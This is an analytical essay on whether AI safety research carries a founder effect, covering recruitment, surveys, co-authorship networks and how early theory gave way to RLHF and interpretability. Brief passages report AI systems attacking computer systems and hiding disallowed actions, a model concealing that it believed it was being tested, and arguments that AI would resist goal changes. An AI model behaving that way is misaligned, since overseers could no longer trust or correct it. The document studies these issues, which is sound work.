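The argument from speed is stronger, but it depends on one of the beliefs that the channels pass on, which is that superhuman AI will arrive soon. Someone who expects it within two years has good reason to skip peer review and hire friends, while someone who expects it in 30 years has time to wait for reviewers and interview strangers. These habits are sensible if the shorter forecast is right, but if it is wrong, they make it less likely that researchers will hear from people who expect a longer wait.

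### How quickly newcomers dilute a view

Suppose 90% of a field holds a view that 30% of outsiders hold, a gap of 60 percentage points. Suppose also that the field grows by 25% a year and nobody leaves. A field of 100 people then gains 25 in the first year. If newcomers resemble outsiders, an average of 7.5 of those 25 hold the view, which brings the total to 97.5 out of 125, or 78%. The gap shrinks to 48 points after one year and to about 6 after ten.

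Now suppose that the field chooses or teaches 80% of its newcomers so that they match current members, and that the rest resemble outsiders. Of the first 25 newcomers, 20 match the members, and 18 of those hold the view. Another 1.5 of the remaining five also hold it. This brings the total to 109.5 of 125 members, or 87.6%. After ten years the gap is still about 40 points, even though nearly nine in ten members joined after the start.

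If g is the growth rate and c is the share of newcomers who match current members, the rule is

gap next year = gap this year × (1 + gc) / (1 + g)

This is the earlier formula for newcomers who convert on arrival, with g/(1+g) as their share of the field. Faster growth has a limited benefit because the multiplier can never fall below c.

| Share of newcomers who match current members | Gap after ten years, growing 25% a year | Gap after ten years, doubling every year |
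|---|---|---|
| 0% | 6 points | 0.1 points |
| 50% | 21 points | 3 points |
| 80% | 40 points | 21 points |
| 95% | 54 points | 47 points |

All these inputs are illustrative. The true value of c probably differs between beliefs, since a course might persuade most people that advanced AI is dangerous without changing their politics. If people who disagree are also more likely to leave, the gap will close more slowly than the formula predicts.

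How long a founding view lasts also depends on whom newcomers copy. Current members drift towards outsiders' opinions as the field grows, so recruits who copy them drift too. If 80% of newcomers instead took their views from the founders' books, and held the founding view as often as the founders did, the gap would settle at 48 points and never close. A fixed reading list can therefore preserve a founding view longer than hiring by friends can, provided that readers accept what it says.

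The formula doesn't include the number of founders, so ten founders and a thousand founders with the same initial gap would leave the same gap ten years later. A small founding group is more likely to start with an unusual mix of views by chance, but how long a founding view stays unusually common depends much more on how the field recruits than on how many people began it.

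## How narrow and how closed is the field today?

How quickly newcomers dilute the founders' views depends on who gets in. The best recent evidence on that comes from one training programme, MATS, which analysed its own admissions in May 2026. Nobody has done the same for the whole field, which has no register of members, so researchers have to piece together its make-up from staff counts, a survey and lists of conference papers.

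### Who gets into MATS

In summer 2022 MATS accepted a third of its applicants. For summer 2026, 2,203 people applied and 126 received offers, or 5.7%, according to MATS's *How many applicants made it to each stage?* Most applied to the empirical track, for people who run experiments on AI models. Language models graded their applications, and MATS combined the grades into one score:

score = 0.50 × research skills + 0.35 × technical execution + 0.15 × soft skills

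MATS counted an applicant's research grade in full if their experience was directly relevant to the projects they wanted to join, but multiplied it by 0.85 if the experience was in an adjacent area and by 0.6 if it was in a distant one. An applicant graded 80 out of 100 on everything would score 80 with directly relevant experience and 64 with distant experience. Roughly the top 600 went on to the final stage, where mentors ranked the people they wanted. The discount is defensible because a short fellowship leaves little time to retrain anyone, but it works against people whose strengths lie in another discipline.

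To gauge whether applicants cared about AI safety for what it considered the right reasons, MATS also asked them to rank AI risks and scored each answer from 0 to 100 by how closely it matched a reference order. MATS's *Do AI-safety engagement signals predict ranking?* reports that mentors ranked 15.1% of the fifth of applicants whose answers matched best, but only 3.8% of the fifth whose answers matched worst. This is the most direct evidence available that a programme in the field tends to admit people who already agree with it.

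The effect on the intake is milder than that fourfold gap suggests. Based on the figures for each fifth, the average match was about 69 among all applicants and 77 among those whom mentors ranked. About one in five of those ranked came from the two-fifths of applicants with the lowest match. Agreement itself may not have helped, since most of the difference arose before the final stage and the scoring formula for the empirical track doesn't include the match. Well-informed applicants may simply have been more likely both to know the expected order and to have done good research.

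Previous involvement in the field mattered surprisingly little. Mentors' choices were barely more predictable than a coin toss from the number of kinds of AI safety activity, such as courses and research programmes, that applicants had taken part in. Connections seem to have helped more. Of the eight types of reference that MATS distinguished, those from AI safety organisations were most strongly linked to selection (MATS, 2026). In earlier cohorts, these references were also modestly linked to mentors' later ratings of participants, but most of that link disappeared after accounting for the rest of the application.

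Some filters may exclude people for no good reason. In three cohorts, a standard coding test predicted who was admitted but not how mentors rated them afterwards, so it would be a poor reason to turn down a good economist. The test might still identify hopeless candidates, since mentors rated only people who had been admitted, most of whom presumably had decent scores.

The intake is less male than the early field was. MATS's *Did demographic outcomes change across cohorts?* reports how many men, women and non-binary people completed an application and stated their gender, and how many of them met the mentors' standard.

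| MATS cohort | Women among applicants | Women among those who met the standard |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 24% | 30% |
| 8 | 27% | 21% |
| 9 | 29% | 31% |
| 10 (summer 2026) | 31% | 28% |

The right-hand column fluctuates because only 47 to 107 people met the standard in each cohort. Across all four cohorts, 7.8% of women and 8.2% of men met it. Women's share is therefore below half mostly because fewer women than men apply, which depends on who hears of the programme and who finds it appealing. Women's share of recent applicants is far above the 3% in LessWrong's 2009 survey and the 18% of American computer science degrees that women were earning then, so the newcomers no longer look more heavily male than computing in general.

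### A bigger field with newer organisations

About 1,100 people worked full time at AI safety organisations in 2025, about 600 on technical research and 500 on policy, governance and advocacy. In 2022 the figures were about 300 and 100. The technical side doubled in three years, growing about 26% a year. In the earlier illustration of dilution, selective recruitment kept a founding view common for a decade at a similar growth rate.

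The 2025 count covers the organisations its compiler could find, with staff numbers estimated from their websites. It lists 10 people at CHAI, but someone who works there put the number at about 18. It includes 25 people at a Cambridge institute, where a staff member said perhaps a quarter of the work concerns the risks of very advanced AI. It also omits many Chinese groups, as well as academics who work on safety outside AI safety organisations. The fivefold growth on the non-technical side is particularly uncertain because it depends on which broad institutes are included.

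Few of these people work at the organisations where the field began. By 2025 FHI had closed and MIRI had turned from technical research to advocacy. Groups that began in 2016 or earlier, including OpenAI and Google DeepMind, had about 88 of the 620 technical staff at active organisations, or one in seven. But a new organisation can carry old assumptions, so this turnover is better evidence against founder's syndrome than against a founder effect. METR, for example, might carry them because it started as a project of Paul Christiano's.

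### The alignment researchers who answered a survey

In early 2024 AE Studio, a technology company that also works on alignment, surveyed about 125 people who described themselves as alignment researchers. *Key takeaways from our alignment research survey* (Berg, Rosenblatt and Pop, 2024) reports that most were under 30 and 84% were male. About 55% called themselves politically progressive to some extent, and only four called themselves conservative. Roughly 40% had been involved for two years or more, and 18% were leading or helping to lead an alignment organisation.

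Berg and colleagues also write that men outnumber women by about nine to one, but if 84% of respondents were men and the rest were women, the ratio would be about five to one. The two figures can both be right only if about 7% of respondents were neither men nor women, or gave no answer.

A more serious problem is that AE Studio recruited almost all of the respondents by posting on LessWrong. Researchers who don't read the forum had little chance of taking part, so the survey can't show how much the field as a whole resembles LessWrong. Suppose a third of alignment researchers read the forum and are 84% male, and the rest are 65% male. The whole field would be about 71% male, but respondents recruited through LessWrong would still be 84% male. AE Studio also donated $40 to an AI safety organisation for each eligible respondent, which may have narrowed the sample further by appealing most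 to people who already liked such organisations.

Some respondents may also not have been alignment researchers. The donations came to $3,720, enough for 93 people rather than 125, so perhaps a quarter were ineligible or didn't claim one. Respondents' affiliations included OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, but also MATS, AI Safety Camp and other training programmes. Somebody on a three-month fellowship counts as much in the averages as the head of a research team. The headcounts are uncertain for the same reason. A university researcher who spends half the week making language models more reliable and half making them more capable might be included in one count and left out of another.

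More than 55% of respondents agreed that alignment should be more multidisciplinary, but they expected other researchers to be lukewarm about the idea. Respondents also thought that existing research didn't cover the range of plausible approaches well. If researchers underestimate how many of their colleagues would welcome outsiders, they may keep hiring as though nobody would. Newcomers could then adopt what they take to be the majority view, even though most people in the field don't hold it.

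Men and women in the survey differed on basic questions, including whether alignment research requires an engineering-style background. The sex ratio may therefore affect the field's ideas, since a group with more women might have set different entry requirements. But the survey included so few women that the size of any such difference is hard to judge.

### How far safety and ethics researchers work together

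Co-authorship is another measure of how closed the field is. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, examined how often AI safety and AI ethics researchers collaborate. They searched 102,329 papers from 12 conference series between 2020 and 2025 for 114 safety terms, such as "reward hacking", and 102 ethics terms, such as "algorithmic bias". They then used a language model to discard papers that were mainly about something else, which left 6,442 papers by 20,690 authors.

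Roytburg and Miller labelled each paper by the share of safety terms among all the safety and ethics terms it matched. About 45% of papers matched only safety terms, 46% only ethics terms and 9.5% some of each. They labelled authors based on their papers. They then built a network of the 4,564 authors with at least two papers, linking any two who had written a paper together, and calculated homophily, the share of links that connect people on the same side.

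The share of ties that stayed within one group was 83.1% overall, 73.5% for safety researchers and 68.2% for ethics researchers. The overall figure is higher than the other two because a tie between the two groups counts once in the total but lowers both groups' figures. For every tie between the groups, there were about 2.8 within safety and 2.1 within ethics.

With two groups of roughly equal size, about half of all ties would stay within a group by chance. To test whether homophily in the real network exceeded chance, the researchers compared it with two null models, which are randomised versions of the network. One kept the network but reassigned the authors' labels at random. The other kept each author's number of ties but changed who was tied to whom. They ran each model 1,000 times, and homophily was significantly higher in the real network than in either.

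The randomised networks don't remove the agreement that arises because an author's label comes from the same papers that create the ties. If two people write a safety paper together and each has one other paper in the sample, half of each person's record is identical. Co-authors will therefore tend to have matching labels even if nobody prefers their own side. Shuffling authors' labels doesn't correct for this, but shuffling papers' labels and then labelling the authors from them would.

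Roytburg and Miller also built a second network, which links papers that share an author and so avoids most of this problem. Homophily was 71.2%, well above chance but clearly lower than in the first network. For safety papers it was 46.5%, so slightly more than half of their links went to ethics papers. A few prolific authors account for much of that mixing. When the team removed the 400 best-connected nodes, homophily among safety papers rose to 62%.

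Among authors with at least two papers, 51% had matched terms from both fields, 27% only safety terms and 22% only ethics terms. An author with only safety papers can't have written with one who has only ethics papers, because the shared paper would be on both their records. Co-authorship ties between these two groups must therefore run through people who matched terms from both fields.

The study's summary also states that 5% of papers carry more than 85% of the connections between the fields, but the detailed results attribute this to authors, not papers. The best-connected 5% of authors lie on 88.1% of the shortest paths between the two sides. When the labels were random, the figure was still 86.4%. A small number of people with many co-authors link up almost any research network, so we can learn very little about safety and ethics in particular from this result.

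The team also calculated how many pairs of researchers could reach each other through a chain of co-authors.

| Maximum steps in the chain | Two safety researchers | Two ethics researchers | One of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4.1% | 2.3% | 1.8% |
| 5 | 23.6% | 15.0% | 16.9% |
| 7 | 40.0% | 29.5% | 33.8% |

Within three steps, researchers are least likely to reach someone from the other field, which is consistent with a real separation between close collaborators. Within five steps, safety researchers are slightly more likely than ethics researchers to reach an ethics researcher. If the field labels were assigned at random, 21.5% of mixed pairs would be connected within five steps, compared with the actual 16.9%. The two fields are therefore partly separate, but much less so than one might conclude from the 83% figure.

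The study combines six years of papers and doesn't report whether the divide widened or narrowed as the fields grew from 510 papers a year in 2020 to 1,871 in 2024. It also doesn't cover preprints, journals or forum posts, where much of the work closest to the founders appears. Its broad safety terms include explainability, jailbreaking (getting a model to ignore its restrictions) and robustness to unfamiliar data, all of which attract people with no particular interest in human extinction.

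### Three populations

"The field" may mean any of three groups, and the evidence above describes some of them better than others. The first is researchers who read and write on LessWrong and the Alignment Forum and often work at small non-profits. The second is people who work on safety at AI companies. The third is academics who publish on safety at ordinary conferences. A person can belong to all three, but the typical members differ.

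The forum-centred researchers are the most likely to show a founder effect, because they use the forums the founders started and read the founders' arguments first-hand. AE Studio's respondents mostly came from this group, and they were young, male and rarely conservative. LessWrong's wider readership has changed, at least in who belongs to it. In a later census with about 550 responses, the median age was 29, compared with 26 in 2012, and nearly two-thirds of respondents had never taken a site survey before.

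There is much less public information about company staff. In the 2025 headcount, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Meta together had about 90 technical safety researchers, which is probably too low given how fast such companies have grown. Whatever their backgrounds, these researchers have an interest in their employer's success and work mainly on its models, and managers can move them to other projects. These conditions come with the job and would apply whoever had founded the field, but they could make company researchers alike in ways that an outsider might wrongly attribute to the founders.

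Companies also recruit outside the older channels. The OpenAI Safety Fellowship, a pilot programme for external researchers, began in September 2026. Its priorities include ethics and privacy-preserving methods as well as safety evaluation and the oversight of AI agents, which is a wider definition of safety than the founders used. Anthropic also runs a fellowship and publishes the research areas it wants fellows to consider. In both programmes, the company strongly influences which questions newcomers work on.

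If publishing on AI safety is enough to belong to the field, academics are by far its largest group. Roytburg and Miller's sample contains 9,634 authors whose papers matched only safety terms, more than 15 times the technical staff in the 2025 headcount. Most worked on safety only briefly, since 87% had just one paper in the sample. The group is narrow mainly in discipline. Nearly all the conferences in the study are in computer science, so it leaves out lawyers and sociologists who write about AI safety in their own fields' journals. Many of these academics would have studied robustness or explainability without the influence of Bostrom or Yudkowsky, because engineers need systems that work.

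A founder effect could therefore be strong in one group and almost absent in another. The forum-centred group might inherit the founders' politics and reading habits, while academics inherit only a few terms or nothing. Averages for "AI safety researchers" depend on how many people from each group are sampled, and the mix in AE Studio's survey was very different from the mix in Roytburg and Miller's sample.

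### How many separate ways in

The number of founder equivalents, one divided by the sum of the squared shares, can also be calculated for entry routes. It would be one if every newcomer came through the same programme, however many programmes existed. Profiles of more than 600 people from nine fellowships for researchers close to their first job in the field allow a rough estimate. MATS had taken about 33% of them, the governance institute GovAI 18%, a programme called ERA 13% and six others between 2 and 10% each. The squared shares add up to about 0.18, so the nine fellowships are equivalent to about 5.5 of equal size.

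That is a fairly even spread, but it probably overstates how independent the routes are. Some of the fellowships share funders, and one in five of their alumni had attended another fellowship. But only about 12% had done so beforehand, so most were new to these programmes. The calculation also leaves out company programmes, ordinary doctoral study and direct hiring. Including those routes would raise the number, perhaps by a lot, but nobody has published how many people use each.

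Technical fellowships were expected to produce 2,000 to 2,500 graduates in 2026, about twice as many people as worked at AI safety organisations a year earlier. Most of those organisations can't absorb so many beginners because they have too few senior researchers to supervise them. Hiring managers therefore look for people who can work alone, and rely heavily on recommendations from colleagues they trust. The fellowships have made it easier to begin in AI safety without knowing anyone, but getting a job still depends a good deal on whom a fellow meets during the fellowship.

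## Which of the founders' problems and methods have survived?

Most early writing on AI risk imagined that a single machine with a single goal would very quickly become far more intelligent than people. A small team therefore had to work out beforehand, mostly through mathematics, how to give it the right goal. Few researchers now accept this whole picture, but some parts of it have survived much better than others.

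### One agent with one goal

The founders took their model of an AI from economics. An agent has a utility function U, which gives every outcome a number according to how much the agent wants it. The agent then chooses the action with the highest expected utility:

expected utility = Σ (probability of the outcome, given the action) × U(outcome)

In the 1940s John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that anyone whose choices between gambles meet a few consistency conditions acts as if they were maximising expected utility, the sum of each outcome's value multiplied by its probability. One condition is that a person who prefers A to B, and B to C, must also prefer A to C. Someone who preferred C to A would pay to swap A for C, C for B and B for A, and would end up with A again and less money. The founders expected a highly intelligent machine to rid itself of such weaknesses, so they could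 reason about its behaviour without knowing how anyone would build it.

In 2008 the AI researcher Steve Omohundro argued that almost any sufficiently advanced AI with a goal would protect itself, resist changes to that goal and acquire resources, because doing so helps achieve nearly any goal. Even a machine whose only goal was to make paperclips, Nick Bostrom's example, would therefore be dangerous.

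Rohin Shah, then a doctoral student at CHAI, objected in 2018 that the theorem rules out much less than people assumed. A robot that only twitches maximises expected utility perfectly if U is 1 for the exact history in which it twitches and 0 for every other history. The theorem alone therefore doesn't imply that a machine will seize resources. That conclusion also requires the assumption that the machine's goals concern some lasting feature of the world, which needs its own evidence. A year later Drexler, the former Extropian, argued that advanced AI might arrive as a collection of services that each did a limited job, so nobody would have to build one all-purpose agent.

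Language models fit neither picture well. Developers first train them to predict text, which lets them play many characters, and then turn them into agents that carry out long tasks. In 2025 Mantas Mazeika and colleagues asked models to choose between many pairs of outcomes. Larger models chose more consistently, so a single utility function described their choices better. Richard Ngo, who has worked at DeepMind and OpenAI, mentions in a history of the field, *What just happened?* (Ngo, 2026), that the choices of OpenAI's GPT-4o implied that it valued a Nigerian life about 20 times as much as an American one.

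The models were answering hypothetical questions, and a model that answers consistently may still not pursue anything for long. But their answers give some support to the founders' expectation that more capable systems would have more coherent preferences. Researchers now try to measure those preferences, which the founders had to deduce.

### A sudden jump

In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good suggested that a machine better than people at designing machines would design an even better one, leading to an "intelligence explosion". Yudkowsky and Hanson argued about this on Overcoming Bias in 2008. Yudkowsky thought that one project might quickly pull far ahead of the rest of the world, while Hanson expected many organisations to improve together and trade with one another. If the jump was sudden, nobody could learn from smaller failures, and whoever built the first such machine would decide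 what happened to everyone.

Ben Garfinkel, a researcher at FHI, criticised the arguments for a jump in a 2018 talk and a 2020 interview with 80,000 Hours. Those arguments tended to rest on a scenario in which AI had barely changed the world until one system appeared that could do everything. He thought this unlikely because AI systems become good at different tasks at different times, so they would have transformed much of the economy before any of them matched people at everything.

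Garfinkel also doubted that self-improvement had to be abrupt, because AI research consists of many tasks that software can take over one at a time. Engineers had used computers to design better computers for decades without an intelligence explosion.

In the same interview, Garfinkel questioned the common inference from "most possible goals would be dangerous" to "an AI will probably have a dangerous goal". Most ways of stacking bricks don't make a house, but builders don't stack them at random. Similarly, developers train a system's abilities and goals together, and can notice bad behaviour along the way. Garfinkel still wanted more people to work on AI risk, but worried that many had built careers on arguments that few had examined closely.

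Christiano made the best-known positive case for gradual change in 2018. By a "slow takeoff" he meant that world output would double within some four-year period before it first doubled within a single year. Doubling in four years takes growth of about 19% a year, so this is slow only by comparison. He argued that somebody will build an AI that is fairly good at improving AI before anyone builds one that is superb at it, and that companies will already be using the weaker one by then.

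The obvious counterexample is that humans have achieved far more than chimpanzees although our brains differ rather little. Christiano replied that evolution had not been selecting chimpanzees for their ability to develop technology, so a modest change could produce a large unexploited gain. AI developers, he argued, constantly look for useful abilities and would find such gains earlier.

Ngo thinks events have vindicated Christiano over Yudkowsky on this point. But many safety researchers now take seriously a new version of the sudden jump, a "software-only singularity", in which AI systems automate AI research and improve very rapidly without waiting for more chips. Ngo counts Christiano among these researchers but does not expect such a singularity himself.

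In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic reports that AI has begun to automate more of the work of building its successors, and proposes to publish how much. The founders imagined a program that improved itself before the world had noticed it, whereas the present worry is about well-known companies whose progress outsiders can at least try to track.

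### Proofs before experiments

MIRI's 2014 technical agenda, by Nate Soares and Benja Fallenstein, rested on a comparison with chess. In 1950 Claude Shannon explained how a computer with unlimited computing power could play perfectly by examining every possible line of play. Engineers then spent decades finding ways to do nearly as well with real computers. Nobody had an equivalent method for alignment, so even with unlimited computing power, MIRI's researchers would not have known what program to write.

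They therefore set the practical difficulties aside and worked on the problems that remained, an approach called agent foundations. Their questions included how a machine could trust a successor more intelligent than itself, and how to build one that lets people correct it. Scott Garrabrant and colleagues produced the best-known result in 2016, a way for a computer to assign and revise probabilities for mathematical claims it has not had time to check, such as whether the trillionth digit of π is a 7. No efficient strategy for betting against these probabilities could win unlimited money while risking only a fixed amount, but the procedure is far too slow to use.

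*Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, published in the same year, took the opposite approach. Its six authors set out five problems that researchers could study on existing systems, and illustrated them with a cleaning robot:

- Side effects: the robot knocks over a vase because nobody told it not to.
- Reward hacking: it switches off its camera so that it can't see any mess.
- Scalable oversight: it has to learn what people want without asking them about everything.
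- Safe exploration: it tries out a wet mop on an electrical socket.
- Distributional shift: it cleans a factory using habits it learned in an office.

Christiano, one of the six, supplied the argument for working this way. In a 2016 essay he considered "prosaic" AI, a system as capable as a person but built without "any fundamentally new ideas about the nature of intelligence". If developers could build such a system by scaling up known methods, safety researchers could start work on those methods at once, without first needing a theory of intelligence.

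The method that came out of this work is called reinforcement learning from human feedback. People look at two pieces of behaviour, A and B, and say which is better. A second model learns to give each one a score r that fits their choices:

probability that people prefer A = 1 / (1 + e^(r(B) − r(A)))

If A scores two points more than B, people should prefer A about 88% of the time. Developers then train the system to earn high scores. In 2017, Christiano and colleagues used about 900 human comparisons to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip, which would have been very hard to specify in a formula. By 2022 OpenAI was using the method on language models. Its raters preferred answers from a model trained this way with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to answers from GPT-3, which had 175 billion.

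### How experiments displaced theory

According to Ngo, insiders brought about this change. Christiano had been active on LessWrong since 2010 and had co-written papers on agent foundations. Legg, who founded DeepMind's safety team, had been an early LessWrong user. Geoffrey Irving moved from OpenAI to DeepMind, helped start its first large language model in 2020 and then led the work on turning one into a chatbot.

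Ngo complains that this kind of safety research became hard to tell apart from building better products. OpenAI researchers worked on WebGPT, a model that could browse the web, partly because looking things up might make a model more honest. ChatGPT drew on that project, and someone who was on the team described ChatGPT to Ngo as "WebGPT minus the Web". Anthropic's first paper presented a general-purpose assistant as an alignment project, although the company had to build the assistant before aligning it.

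Some researchers also defended faster progress with an argument about "overhangs". If the hardware available for AI doubles every year, a method introduced three years late can use eight times as much hardware, and its effects will be more abrupt. Using the method early might therefore make the later stages smoother. Ngo objects that people tended to pick whatever they wanted to speed up and then assume that something else would limit progress.

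In the long discussion that followed Ngo's post, Sam Marks, who leads Anthropic's work on scalable oversight, agreed that he would have made the same choices as Christiano and that alignment work had made AI more valuable commercially. But he thought this commercial effect was almost inevitable, because many of the faults that annoy customers are alignment faults, and because researchers have to test simple methods first to tell what complicated ones add. He wanted a more careful estimate of the benefits, such as models that mostly don't cause havoc and that reason in text people can read.

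Another commenter defended the overhang argument by restating it, saying everyone accepted that faster work would bring dangerous AI sooner, but the hope was to have more months to study systems that were close to dangerous. A third had once found the argument very convincing but now thought recent events counted against it. This commenter still doubted it would have helped if everyone worried about AI had stayed away, because Google, Facebook and Nvidia would have carried on.

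In the discussion, Ngo withdrew his criticism that Dario Amodei had been unwilling to hold back a paper on how models improve with size, after a reader pointed to evidence that OpenAI had delayed it for about six months. He also accepted that the comparison between the models with 1.3 billion and 175 billion parameters might overstate the benefit of human feedback, because OpenAI had trained the smaller one to please the same kind of raters who then judged it.

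These replies mostly concern motives and consequences. They give no reason to doubt the order of events, which matters more for a founder effect. Theory declined largely because influential members of the founding cohort changed their minds or had never shared MIRI's approach. Since Christiano and Amodei also belong to that cohort, one could even call human feedback a founders' method. It has survived, while the earliest founders' method has nearly disappeared.

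Ngo's earlier essay, *The ML ontology and the alignment ontology* (2026), contrasts the basic concepts of machine learning with those of the alignment founders. A commenter on the essay recalled that OpenAI's 2023 work on training strong models with labels from weaker ones was meant to translate alignment into terms that machine learning researchers could use, and thought the attempt had not worked.

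### Misalignment, misuse and institutions

The founders wrote mainly about AI whose makers meant well. Misuse looked like the lesser problem because a dictator who wanted to rule the world with a superhuman AI would first have to make it obey, and nobody knew how.

The founders did pay some attention to institutions. *Racing to the Precipice*, a 2013 FHI paper by Armstrong, Bostrom and Carl Shulman, modelled teams that compete to build the first powerful AI and can go faster by taking fewer precautions. In the model, adding teams raised the risk of disaster. Letting teams know how far along their rivals were could also raise it, because a team that knew it was slightly behind had more reason to skip precautions.

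Others widened the list of dangers soon afterwards. In 2018 a report by 26 authors, some of them from FHI and OpenAI, covered how criminals, terrorists and governments might use AI for fraud, attacks and propaganda. A year later Remco Zwetsloot and Allan Dafoe argued that the categories of "accident" and "misuse" leave out some risks. For example, AI might make each side in a military standoff more willing to strike first, even if no machine failed and nobody broke a rule. Christiano described how people could lose control without a machine seizing power. They would train AI systems on whatever they could measure, such as profits or reported crimes, and these measures would drift further from what people cared about until nobody could correct the course.

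By 2026, companies' plans put misuse on a par with loss of control. According to *Whose Safety?* (Silva and Oduro, 2026), the leading developers' safety frameworks converge on three dangers: help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; offensive hacking; and loss of control. Most set no threshold for discrimination. Exceptions include Nvidia's framework, under which large-scale discrimination triggers an ethics committee review, and Cohere's, which covers harm from ordinary use.

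There is now better evidence of misalignment than the founders could offer. Jack Lindsey of Anthropic reports that Claude and other AI systems have attacked real people's computer systems and have tried to cover up actions that were not allowed (Lindsey, 2026, *Interpretability team priorities update*). The founders predicted that machines would act against their makers' wishes and conceal it. Machines now sometimes do this, though these incidents are nothing like a takeover.

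### From one small team to an industry

If the first very powerful AI would decide everything, the safest plan might be to build it yourself. As Ngo understands it, MIRI reasoned roughly that developers probably couldn't align a system built with ordinary methods, so it should try to build one on better theoretical foundations. MIRI also kept much of its research private because it feared helping others build AI faster.

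The amount of computing required made this plan unrealistic. OpenAI used about 10,000 graphics processors to train GPT-3, far more than a charity of MIRI's size could have bought. Part of the idea survived in the companies, where people who worried about AI argued that it was better for them to lead than to let somebody more careless do so. OpenAI and Anthropic both hired safety researchers on roughly that understanding, but both companies have investors and thousands of employees, and they compete with each other.

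The field now does political work as well as technical research. Nearly half of the people in the 2025 headcount worked on policy, governance or advocacy, and MIRI had turned to advocacy. Ngo observed in February 2026 that the safety researchers around LessWrong were focusing a lot on governance. Anthropic notes that its chief executive has called for coordination to slow development of the most advanced AI, and it plans to let outside evaluators from several organisations work inside the company. One of Ngo's commenters imagined merging a dozen safety organisations under one boss who would set their strategy, and another replied that non-profits rarely merge.

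### What safety researchers publish

Silva and Oduro give the widest view of the field's current output. They analysed 69,290 papers accepted between 2020 and 2025 at ten conferences on machine learning, language processing and AI ethics. They used a language model to sort the papers, based on titles and abstracts, into safety, ethics, reliability or everything else. A second pass removed papers in which safety or ethics was only a side issue, leaving 2,182 safety papers and 4,226 ethics papers.

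Another language model's labels matched the original ones about 98% of the time on whether a paper belonged to either field, and 85% of the time on whether the concern was central enough to keep the paper. The totals are therefore less certain than the broad trends.

Safety grew from 34 papers in 2020, or 0.5% of the total, to 1,282 in 2025, or 6.4%, and overtook ethics. Three topics make up 72% of it:

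| Topic | What the researchers do | Safety papers, 2020–2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | Study what happens inside a model | 761 |
| Red-teaming | Attack a model to find out how it can go wrong | 422 |
| Alignment training | Train a model to behave as intended | 398 |
| Scalable oversight | Help people supervise work they can't easily judge | 113 |
| Agent foundations | Develop the theory of ideal agents | 37 |
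| Scheming and deception | Study models that hide their aims | 14 |
| Dangerous-capability evaluations | Test for abilities such as weapon design | 11 |

Agent foundations fell from 17.6% of safety papers at these conferences in 2020 to 0.6% in 2025, even though the number of agent foundations papers went from about six to about eight. Its share fell because researchers in the rest of the field published far more.

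About 94% of safety papers rely on automated metrics, such as a model's score on a benchmark, compared with 69% of ethics papers. Only about 1% of safety papers study people. The founders worked mostly by argument and proof, so the reliance on metrics more likely came from machine learning. The study has no equivalent figure for ordinary machine learning papers, though, so it can't show whether safety researchers differ from other machine learning researchers in this respect.

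About 97% of the safety papers appeared at machine learning and language-processing conferences, which is almost the same as the share of all papers in the sample (97.5%). The figure is therefore little evidence that safety researchers preferred those conferences. Ethics papers were the exception, with a third appearing at the three small ethics conferences.

Silva and Oduro's definition of safety also determined part of their result. They chose a narrow definition, close to the one in companies' frameworks, because the companies' definition governs which risks lead them to act. Silva and Oduro's definition counts interpretability research as safety even when it uses toy models, which raises that topic's share. It classes most work on social bias as ethics and most work on robustness as reliability. Roytburg and Miller's earlier study used a wider definition. Of 1,882 papers that it labelled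 as safety and that both studies cover, Silva and Oduro classed only 27% as safety.

Their main argument is that safety research ignores harm to Black people. Eight of the 2,182 safety papers mention race, and none names Black communities. The definition makes such a low count more likely, so they also checked the words authors used. Only three of the 254 papers focused on race described racial harm in the language of safety. Even researchers who found that filters for toxic language harm speakers of African American English presented this as an ethics problem, although the filters are a safety measure.

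The paper traces the omission partly to the founders' moral outlook. Its counts fit that explanation, but the habits of machine learning conferences could also explain them. The four machine learning conferences in the sample published 3,307 safety and ethics papers, of which only 30 focused on race.

The central fears of founders such as Bostrom and Yudkowsky are also nearly absent from these conferences. Scheming, control, dangerous capabilities and biological risk together account for 28 papers, or 1.3%. Their share of all AI safety research is surely higher, because the study left out workshops, preprints and company reports, where researchers publish much of their work on these subjects.

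### The rise and retreat of mechanistic interpretability

Mechanistic interpretability, which studies the internal workings of models to explain their behaviour, shows how a few people can steer such a field. Chris Olah, another author of *Concrete Problems*, led much of the early work at Google, OpenAI and then Anthropic. Neel Nanda worked with Olah at Anthropic before leading a team at DeepMind, and has mentored dozens of newcomers through MATS.

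From 2023 many researchers adopted a tool called the sparse autoencoder. A model represents what it is processing as a long list of numbers, x, in which many concepts overlap. The autoencoder tries to rebuild x from a few "features" out of a very large set, by making this quantity as small as possible:

‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ |fᵢ|

Here x̂ is the rebuilt list, fᵢ is how strongly feature i is active, and λ sets the penalty for using many features at once. In 2024 Anthropic found a feature in one of its models that responded to the Golden Gate Bridge. When researchers strengthened that feature, the model mentioned the bridge in almost every answer.

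In early 2025 Nanda's team tried using such features to detect harmful requests and found that a much simpler method, a weighted sum of the model's internal numbers, did better. That December, Nanda, Engels, Conmy and colleagues (2025) announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that the team had moved away from ambitious reverse-engineering towards problems where they could measure progress. In a talk, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (2025), Nanda cited Anthropic's study of a model that could tell when it was being tested, in which adding a chosen direction to the model's internal numbers had worked better than more complex techniques.

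Anthropic's team followed a year later. Lindsey writes that the team used to aim mainly to understand a model's mechanisms fully, but now favours work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it out, so people who read only the written reasoning will miss more.

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) is an example of the newer work. It describes a pair of language models. One turns a model's internal numbers into an ordinary sentence, and the other tries to recover the numbers from that sentence. The more accurately it recovers them, the more information the sentence must contain. Before releasing Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic used the method to find cases where the model believed it was being tested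 but did not say so.

There is a good case that the original enthusiasm for interpretability was a fashion. A handful of people made the subject attractive, trained many of those who took it up, and worked for the companies with the most money to spend on it. In the discussion of Ngo's history, Marks said many interpretability researchers thought the field was unhealthy and full of illusory progress. Ngo exempts Olah's early work from that criticism, but not most of the work that followed.

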